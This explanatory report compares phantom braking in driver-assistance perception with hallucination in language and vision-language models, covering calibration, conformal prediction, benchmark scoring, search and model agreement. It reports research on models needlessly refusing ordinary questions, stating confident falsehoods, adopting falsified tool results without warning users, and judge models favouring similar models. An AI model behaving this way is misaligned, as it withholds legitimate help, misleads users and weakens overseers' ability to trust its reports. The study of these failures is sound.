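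*Gaussian YOLOv3* (2019) is an early example. It combines the uncertainty it predicts for each box's coordinates with the confidence score to remove false positives. Its mean average precision was higher than the original detector's by 3.09 points on one driving dataset and 3.5 on another. Part of this gain comes from having fewer misplaced boxes around real objects, which such tests also count as false positives.

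The predicted spread is a weaker clue for true phantoms because it measures uncertainty about where an object's edges are, assuming the object exists. A dark shadow or a photograph of a pedestrian has sharp edges, so a detector could locate it precisely. Beemelmanns and colleagues checked the spread only for correct detections, because a phantom has no true position to compare with. A good result in that check therefore doesn't show whether the spread would distinguish phantoms from real objects.

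### Tests for unfamiliar input

Other methods compare each detection with the training data. In a simple version, the software takes the list of numbers that represents an object inside the network, measures its distance from the average for familiar objects, and rejects the detection if the distance is above a limit. Engineers usually set the limit so that the test keeps 95 percent of detections in familiar images (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*). The test therefore discards about one detection in twenty even in the conditions the detector was trained for, and most of those are likely to be real objects.

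Published results for these tests contain errors. Wu and colleagues found that up to 13 percent of the objects in test images meant to show only unfamiliar classes belonged to familiar ones. Earlier studies counted a detector's correct identification of a car in such an image as a false positive, so the tests probably work better than those studies reported.

Wu and colleagues then tried to prevent the false detections instead of filtering them afterwards. They retrained detectors on images of things that resemble familiar objects, so that the detectors would treat those things as background. This reduced false detections on unfamiliar objects by 91 percent for a YOLO detector trained on driving images. Retraining also avoids the extra computation of running a separate filter.

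Still, most of these unfamiliar objects are real. A detector that labels a camel as a car has made a mistake, but the vehicle should still brake. If retraining makes the detector treat the camel as background, it removes a false positive from the test but causes the detector to miss a real obstacle on the road. The method is safe only if something else, such as lidar, can find solid obstacles without recognising them. The 91 percent figure also does not show how the retrained detector would handle a shadow or a bridge on an otherwise ordinary road.

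Unfamiliarity tests are better suited to warning that a whole scene is abnormal. In *OCCUQ* (2025), software that maps the occupied space around a car used a familiarity estimate to recognise artificially corrupted scenes more reliably than dropout or ensembles did. A car could respond to such a warning by slowing down or handing over to the driver, even if the software could not tell which object was false.

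A second model can provide a more independent check. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* notes that detectors are typically overconfident, which makes their outputs a poor basis for spotting unfamiliar objects. It proposes adding a generative image model trained for a different purpose and treating inconsistency between the two models as a warning. This could expose a cloud of exhaust that the detector labels as a car. It would probably help much less with a photograph of a pedestrian, because both models' outputs would be consistent with a pedestrian.

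### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to set an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true value at a chosen rate. Suppose engineers want an interval that contains the true position of a box's left edge at least 90 percent of the time. They take 999 labelled cases that the detector has not trained on, measure the error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 900th error is 12 pixels, they extend the interval 12 pixels to either side of each new prediction.

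The reasoning is simple. If the new case is the same kind of case as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 900 is 90 percent. In general, with n calibration cases and an accepted failure rate α, the margin is the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds for any detector because a poor one gets wider intervals. It requires the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution. It is also an average over all cases, so the intervals could contain the true edge for 95 percent of cars and 60 percent of cyclists and still meet the target if cars are common enough.

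A box has four edges, so if the margin at each edge fails in 10 percent of cases, up to 40 percent of boxes could have at least one edge outside its margin. For a 90 percent guarantee on the whole box, each edge may fail in only 2.5 percent of cases. Ries and colleagues used the looser 10 percent setting, which guarantees 60 percent, and the margins contained 71 to 74 percent of whole boxes in a large driving dataset. This guarantee covers only the positions of real objects, so it doesn't limit phantom detections.

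A related method, conformal risk control, sets the confidence threshold itself. For each threshold, engineers calculate R, the average share of real objects missed per calibration image. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 images and a limit of 20 percent, R can be at most 19.2 percent. The expected share of misses in a new image is then at most 20 percent, provided the new image is exchangeable with the others.

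Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear days to miss at most 20 percent of objects. At night, it missed 28 to 36 percent. Separate night-time thresholds brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Most of these would not make a car brake, since many would be outside its path or vanish in the next frame, but a tracker would still have to remove a very large number of phantoms. The method also requires knowing the current conditions, and the researchers' attempts to recognise the weather from camera images did not reliably identify fog.

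A better threshold would not have solved the night-time problem. When Taylor and colleagues fixed how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed the weighted total of false alarms and misses by no more than 3 percent. Even when they kept every box with a score above 0.001, the detector missed between 11 and 18 percent of objects, which only a better detector or another sensor can recover.

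Changes less obvious than nightfall also break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a test in which changing how often each class appeared, while using the original images, was enough to violate it. Class frequencies change similarly when a car moves from a motorway to a street full of cyclists. Engineers can recalibrate, but they first have to collect labelled data from the new setting. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations of exchangeability as "all too common" and treats measuring the resulting loss of coverage as a separate problem.

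### Driving with doubtful objects

An uncertainty estimate prevents phantom braking only if the planner uses it. The planner that Taş and Stiller proposed combines a plan to drive on with a plan to yield, and gives them the weights

w(drive on) = (1 − p) × TN + p × FP

w(yield) = p × TP + (1 − p) × FN,

where p is the existence probability and the other terms are the detector's probabilities of true negatives, false positives, true positives and false negatives. Suppose the detector is right 95 percent of the time in both directions. For a doubtful object with p = 0.2, the weights are 0.77 for driving on and 0.23 for yielding, so the car slows only slightly. For a phantom with p = 0.95, they are about 0.10 and 0.90, and the car yields almost as firmly as it would for a real obstacle.

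The planner always keeps a full stop available, which protects the car if p is too low for a real object, but it has no similar protection if p is too high for a phantom.

Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020), in *Driving Through Ghosts*, had a neural network learn how to respond to doubtful objects. Their software draws an overhead map of the surroundings, in which an object with a confidence of 0.3 appears fainter than one with 0.9. They trained the network on 175,000 frames of simulated driving to imitate an autopilot that was given the true position of every object. They added phantoms to the map but not to the simulated world, so the autopilot drove straight through them and the network learned when it could do the same.

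They tested the network in a different simulated town, with phantoms that typically lasted two or three frames:

| Driving network | Average speed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No phantoms on the map | 4.2 m/s | 0% |
| Phantoms, confidence ignored | 3.2 m/s | 0% |
| Phantoms, low-confidence objects removed | 4.0 m/s | 5% |
| Phantoms, confidence shown on the map | 4.2 m/s | 5% |

The confidence map restored the speed lost to phantoms, slightly better than removing objects below a confidence threshold did. But the networks using either method had collisions, while the network that treated every phantom as real drove slowly and had none. Bühler and colleagues caution that the collision figures have little statistical weight, though the pattern is what one would expect if the faster networks sometimes ignored real objects with low confidence scores.

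The experiment also made the task easier than it is on a road. The researchers drew phantoms' confidence scores from a distribution of mostly low values and real objects' scores from one of mostly high values. Performance held up when they shifted these distributions, and a test with a simulated lidar detector also gave reasonable results. However, they explicitly excluded unfamiliar situations in which confidence no longer tracks error, which is when a car most needs a warning.

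### Confidently wrong about the same phantom

A well-calibrated detector can still give the same phantom a high score every time. If 9,500 of the 10,000 detections it scores at 0.95 are real, it is perfectly calibrated at that score. Ten of the 500 phantoms might come from one unusual type of overpass and hardly affect the average. But a truck that passes such an overpass every day would get a phantom scored at 0.95 each time. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because it would also lower the scores of the 9,500 real objects.

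The other methods can fail on the same overpass for a related reason. If the training images contained no overpass of that type, every member of an ensemble may have learned the same misleading shortcut, and their agreement then makes the phantom look more certain. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the five members shared the part of the network that extracts features from the image, so an error there would affect all of them. Dropout varies a single network that has the same gap in its training. A familiarity test may catch the overpass, unless the network represents it much like a truck. Conformal prediction relies on errors measured on calibration images, which may contain no such overpass either.

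In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments with simple images, networks made closely correlated errors even when trained on separate data, which suggests how strong this effect can be. All these methods re-examine the evidence that produced the phantom, and they work best when that evidence is weak or inconsistent, as with rain or a distant object. To reject a clear and repeatable phantom, a car needs different evidence, such as a distance measurement from another sensor or a record that earlier vehicles braked needlessly at the same place.

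It is hard to judge how much of this research has reached cars on sale. Four of the researchers behind *GroupEnsemble* work at Mercedes-Benz, and Toyota Research Institute supported *Driving Through Ghosts*, so manufacturers are interested. Neither paper describes using its method in a production car. NHTSA had to ask Honda for its required false positive rate and the curve relating correct detections to false alarms, which suggests even the regulator did not have those figures. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a production system's confidence is well calibrated, or whether its braking software takes that confidence into account.

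## How confident false statements arise in generative models

A language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, has the same weakness as a detector in that it produces an output for almost any input, even an unfamiliar one. A detector may give an unusual overpass a confidence score of 0.95, and a chatbot may state a stranger's birthday in a fluent sentence even though the date never appeared in its training data.

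### Likely text and true text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a vast collection of writing. During post-training, the second stage, developers refine its answers with good examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks.

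Suppose a model is continuing a text that ends with "Her birthday is the seventh of". It will almost certainly produce a month next. If the training data often mention her birthday, the model gives most of the probability to the right month. If they never mention it, the model spreads the probability over all twelve months, and the software still picks one. The sentence is equally fluent in both cases, because the model learned its form from millions of other sentences and only the month depends on a fact about her.

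In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. The model gave three different dates, all between January and July, although his birthday is in autumn.

### Why training leaves errors on rare facts

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes. They compare writing with the simpler task of deciding whether a statement is valid. Imagine a collection in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. The researchers prove that, approximately,

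share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

The exact formula subtracts one correction that is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, and another, δ, that is small when the model is well calibrated. If a model cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it sorts about half of them wrongly, so nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong. The result is useful because it shows that the causes of sorting errors, which researchers have studied for decades, also produce false text.

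One cause is that some facts follow no pattern. A network cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many are missing from the training data. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in that data are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20 percent of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A model that names a random date for each of these people is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20 percent after pretraining.

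The full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of facts that appear once and N the number of training examples. With s at 20 percent and perfect calibration, 100 million examples give a minimum error rate of 18 percent. With one million examples the minimum is only 7.7 percent, because the statistical correction is larger.

This bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Post-training can make a model answer "I don't know" much more often than that answer appears in its training text, which raises δ and weakens the bound. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". OpenAI, where most of the researchers work, likewise says in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that models can avoid hallucination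 by abstaining when uncertain.

Generative models also make errors unrelated to rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model processes tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after post-training largely because of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Of the ten they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but less than for a fair answer with false details.

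Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on all 40, it should get about 8 right and 32 wrong.

| Points for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 60 |
| −1 | 36 | 60 |
| −3 | −28 | 60 |

With no penalty for errors, the model that guesses ranks higher, although about a third of its answers on this test are false.

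The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. (The paper prints 2 points for 75 percent, which doesn't match its own formula.)

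The break-even rule for braking also applies to a model deciding whether to answer a question. A wrong answer corresponds to a false alarm, and withholding a right answer corresponds to a miss. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, which encourages models to guess, just as a car designed with no penalty for false alarms would brake for every shadow.

A peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only which strategy earns the most points, not how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers' pursuit of those points.

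Another incentive comes from human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Developers use such ratings to train reward models, which score answers during post-training, so this preference directly shapes the chatbot and would continue to do so even if benchmarks improved.

Penalties also work only if the model's confidence is informative. A model that gives a wrong date a 90 percent probability will still state it when the threshold for answering is 75 percent.

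Long answers are harder to fit into the scheme. If a biography contains 40 claims, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 45 percent. A rule that required 75 percent confidence in the whole text would suppress this biography, even though it would contain less than one error on average. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination for such answers. They also note that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores higher than admitting uncertainty.

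### How often current models give false answers

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In late 2026 the lowest rates were 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 percent for Command A+.

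A rate of 4 percent means that a model gave false answers to 4 percent of the questions it did not get right, not 4 percent of all questions. If it got 60 of 100 questions right, that would be 1.6 false answers among the other 40. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, was 46, behind Gemini 4 Carbon's 54. If the net score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures imply this comparison:

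| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial or declined | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For a legal citation or a drug dose, most people would want Gemini 4 Carbon, which declines more often.

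Accuracy has improved quickly. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis recorded a best score of 56 percent. It has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two versions' hallucination rates are not comparable.

Another recent test, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, measures consistency by counting how many easy questions a model answers correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). This standard is strict because a model that answers a question correctly 99.9 percent of the time has only a 90 percent chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. The risk of error for someone who asks once is therefore much smaller than the remaining 7.6 percent suggests.

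### Objects that are not in the picture

The closest equivalent of a phantom detection is an object that a vision-language model describes but the image doesn't contain. In most of these models, one part of the network turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the text of the question. The language model still produces its answer as a series of likely tokens, and after "a table with four", the word "chairs" is likely whether or not the image shows any.

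*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) describes two standard tests. CHAIR counts the objects that a model mentions when describing an image but that are absent from it. If 100 descriptions mention 500 objects, of which 25 are absent, and those 25 appear in 20 of the descriptions, the rate is 5 percent per object and 20 percent per description. The rate per object corresponds to one minus a detector's precision. POPE asks the model yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

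Other tests define hallucination more broadly. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) tests models on road images and also counts missed objects and wrong quantities as hallucinations, so a high hallucination score could come from misses alone.

A model may even describe an image it was never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying any. The models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it often named urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. A patient whose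 photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

Four models also kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on image benchmarks without the images. That accuracy came partly from clues in the questions, so it doesn't prove that the models ignore an image when they have one. But GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess. The models in the study are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

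### Driving questions without the evidence

A driving model that answers from the wording of a question instead of the image is useless as a sensor. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models for this using DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about road scenes, with normal, damaged and completely black images.

On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0 percent with the camera image and 59.5 percent with a black one. People with the normal image scored 93.3 percent, and random guessing would give about 33 percent. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the picture, which probably helped the models guess. Some models relied on the image more, and the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0 to 23.5 percent without it. When the question mentioned the image fault, some models more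 often replied that they could not tell, so they could apparently recognise the problem but did not raise it on their own.

Newer results partly correct this picture. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five small models on images with added glare, fog, blur or blocked areas. On questions about objects and their positions, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1 to 29.5 percent, so its answers clearly depended on the image. But its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 percent. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 92 percent on clear images and 93 percent with glare, so it did not become less confident as its accuracy fell.

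In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) asked each question twice, once with all the images needed to answer it and once with some missing. The second version might leave out, for example, the earlier frames that would show whether a car was moving, though the car itself often remained visible. The right response to this version was to abstain.

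| Model | Right with full evidence | Answered without it | Abstained needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 30.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 50.7% | 11.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 13.2% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 59.0% | 17.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 70.6% | 6.6% |

On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83.2 percent of the time with full evidence, but it both answered correctly with full evidence and abstained without it on only 1.1 percent of the pairs. A single frame rarely shows whether a car is moving, but the model answered anyway. These are small open models that had no special training for the task. Such training greatly reduced unsupported answers in two of them. The largest commercial models may behave differently.

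Some experimental driving models write a short explanation before they choose a path. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such models in a simulator and checked their explanations for objects that weren't there. In scenes with a pedestrian in the car's lane, 50 to 72 percent of explanations from the model ORION mentioned an absent object, depending on the distance. Those figures exclude a phantom car that ORION kept listing at the same coordinates. For NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, the rate was 17 to 19 percent.

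ORION's phantoms may be fairly harmless, because the meaning of its explanations had little influence on how it drove. Alpamayo's explanations did affect its driving. On an empty suburban road, it showed a generative model's form of phantom braking, tending to get stuck while its explanations cited speed bumps and animals that did not exist. It did not finish the route in any of its four attempts. However, Alpamayo had trained on real roads rather than on the simulator's artificial images, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in real traffic.

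### Refusing without need

A model can also fail by declining a question it could safely answer, much as a car can fail by braking on an empty road. The table above shows that Molmo2-ER both abstained needlessly and answered without evidence more often than Gemma-4-12B, so more needless refusals do not necessarily mean fewer false answers. Changing Molmo2-ER's threshold for answering would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, whereas Gemma was better at recognising which questions the images could answer.

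Many refusals have nothing to do with uncertainty, because developers also train models, or add filters, to decline requests that might help someone cause harm. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, recorded refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions for Claude Fable 5. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the system handed about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Handing over a task is milder than refusing it, much as slowing down is milder than an emergency stop. These rates don't show how many of the requests were harmless, but benchmark questions mostly test ordinary professional and scientific skills.

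Real danger is rare, so most activations of a good emergency brake are false, and needless refusals are hard to avoid for the same reason. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so 91 percent of its refusals would be needless. The filter may still be worthwhile if a single harmful answer could do enormous damage.

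### Phantoms and hallucinations compared

Perception systems and generative models can both be confident about input unlike their training data, and the same input sometimes misleads both. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) found that shadows, reflections and tyre marks lowered the accuracy of conventional lane detectors by 5.27 percent and a score for the answers of vision-language driving models by 2.03 percent. These are different measures, so they don't show which kind of system is more robust.

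Perception systems differ from text models mainly in how much new evidence they receive. In ten seconds, a sensor running at ten frames a second gives a car 100 frames that could contradict a phantom detection. A text model may have no measurements against which to check the statements it generates. Its training ended months earlier, and it receives no new information unless the user provides it or the software runs a search.

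A real car must obey the laws of physics, so software can check for a phantom by testing whether the detected car behaves like a solid object. Software can't test a false birthday from a language model this way, because any date is physically possible. It can check arithmetic or run code, but it can usually check a quotation or a court case only against a source.

Phantom detections often disappear within a second, but a false sentence stays in the text the model uses to generate its next words. If a chatbot has placed a town in the wrong country, it will probably give the wrong currency and emergency number too. Asadi and colleagues describe the same effect when a model invents the contents of a missing image and the rest of the conversation builds on them.

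There are exceptions in both kinds of system. The phantom at the Kentucky overpass recurs for truck after truck, while DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time. Repetition can expose an unstable error in either, but not a stable one.

Confidence is also harder to read from text than from a detector's output, which includes one score for each object. A language model's probabilities apply to particular wordings, so "7 March" and "the seventh of March" split the probability of a single fact. A paragraph with 20 claims has no separate score for each claim.

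A car has to keep going, slow down or stop, and any of these can cause a crash. A chatbot can usually take a minute to look something up, or say that it doesn't know, without endangering anyone. But its users are less likely to notice an error, because they often ask questions they don't know the answer to, whereas a driver can see that the road is empty.

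## Which remedies carry over to generative models

Users often miss a chatbot's false answers, so most of the checking has to happen before an answer reaches them. The measures engineers tried against phantom detections suggest four ways to do this: consulting a second source, asking the same model again or asking other models, estimating the model's uncertainty, and declining to answer below a confidence threshold. All four catch some errors, but they are weakest when the check relies on the model that made the error or on one trained on similar data.

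### Retrieved documents as a second sensor

Many chatbots can search the web and add what they find to the text they work from, which is the nearest thing they have to a new measurement. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps on deliberately difficult questions. Each conversation had three questions, and the models had to cite sources. A judging system then looked up the sources and checked a sample of claims against the full text. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support it. For programming questions, the researchers instead counted responses that contained invented packages or functions.

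| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by 29 percent, although each model did slightly worse with search in one subject. On research papers, search mainly fixed the references. The share of claims with a wrong reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Claude and from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2. Even with search, the source did not support 29.5 percent of Claude's claims and 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open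 from the links they found. A reader who only checks that the cited paper exists would miss most of these errors.

Ordinary questions produce far fewer false claims. OpenAI examined answers to real ChatGPT requests and found that 4.5 percent of claims from the thinking version of GPT-5 were incorrect, compared with 12.7 percent from the older o3. The number of correct claims per response was similar (7.2 and 7.7), so GPT-5 did not lower its error rate just by writing less. Both models could browse the web, so web access does not explain the difference.

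Search may add little when a model already knows the answer. In *WildSEEK* (2026), switching it on barely changed factuality scores, by +0.006 for GPT-5.4 and −0.026 for Claude 4.6. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), search helped all the tested models detect and correct hallucinations, but the stronger models gained only marginally. Likewise, a second sensor can only improve on the first where the first is wrong or uncertain.

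Searching more does not guarantee better references either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) compared two deep research agents, which browse in many steps before writing a report, with ordinary models that can search. The agents invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the ordinary models. But the two agents differed widely. Google's produced about 113 links per question and invented 13.3 percent of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's produced 41 and invented 3.5 percent, or between one and two per report. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, though they couldn't verify this. Any developer could enforce this rule by checking links against the browsing record, without relying on the model's judgment.

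### When the source is wrong

When a source contradicts what a model learned in training, the two-sensor calculation gives a rough way to decide between them. Suppose the model's memory is right 90 percent of the time on some kind of question, the search results are right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, there is a 68 percent chance that the search results are right (0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05)). For famous facts that the model gets right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance is only 2 percent.

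According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, models behave somewhat like this, relying on memory for well-known facts and deferring to the source when they are less sure. But in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that models deferred much too readily. The researchers gave 14 models a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code, then replaced the relevant part of each result with something plausible but false.

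| Tool | Model used the false result | Model used it despite answering correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model's summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The 68 percent figure overstates how much the models were at fault. Some questions had answers that change often, so the models were right to prefer a search to their memory. A person who found the same wrong answer on several pages might also accept it. But the models also gave up more than half of their correct answers about facts that never change. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. The arithmetic errors are even harder to excuse, because the models could do most of the problems themselves. Four larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, did better on search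 but still gave up 33 to 40 percent of their correct answers.

The models often produced evidence of the conflict but did not use it. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of the cases where they then used a false result from running code, and in most of those cases they had also written down the correct value. Across search and code, only 4.2 percent of the final answers that used a false result included a warning to the user. Six models used a false result 40.2 percent of the time when it came from the code tool, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same output. The two situations also differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the models had learned to trust a result because it came from a tool.

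Telling models to verify conflicting results lowered their use of false ones from 40.2 to 30.4 percent for code and from 75.4 to 70.0 percent for search, without reducing accuracy when the tools were right. Telling them to compare search results with prior knowledge lowered the search figure further, to 67.6 percent, but also reduced accuracy with correct results from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. Training gave mixed results. The best method Yang and colleagues tried on one Qwen model cut its use of false search results by 4.7 percentage points, but also cut its accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports a much larger gain from a different method, which improved on earlier approaches by 22.89 percent when the retrieved text was false, with no loss when it was accurate.

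A model can also resist sources too strongly. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower at answering from a supplied text when the text contradicted what it had learned. A lawyer asking about a new statute needs the model to follow the supplied text. Engineers can measure how often a particular radar is wrong and build that into the fusion software, but a web search may return different pages each time, with unknown error rates. A second source helps generative models as it helps sensor fusion, but without known error rates there is no equally good rule for settling conflicts.

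### Repeated answers and several models

Asking one model the same question several times is the simplest form of redundancy. It exposes errors that vary, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. It does little to expose an error the model has learned and repeats, just as a second lidar of the same type would have done little to help Amazon's MK30 drones.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed an exercise in which participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 percent of cases. The agreed answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often, and its agreed answer was then wrong 36 percent of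 the time, although the two models had similar overall accuracy. These models are now old, but a smaller check on three Claude models found the same kind of overconfidence.

Using different models should give better protection if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. In one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. Mistakes in the answer key may explain a little of this overlap, because two good models that gave the same right answer would both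 be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82 percent of questions, so raw agreement means little. The basic correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

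which is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. Goel and colleagues extended it to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the models' probabilities. By this measure, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

When one model grades another, mistakes they share can distort the results. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

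Choosing a judge from another model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

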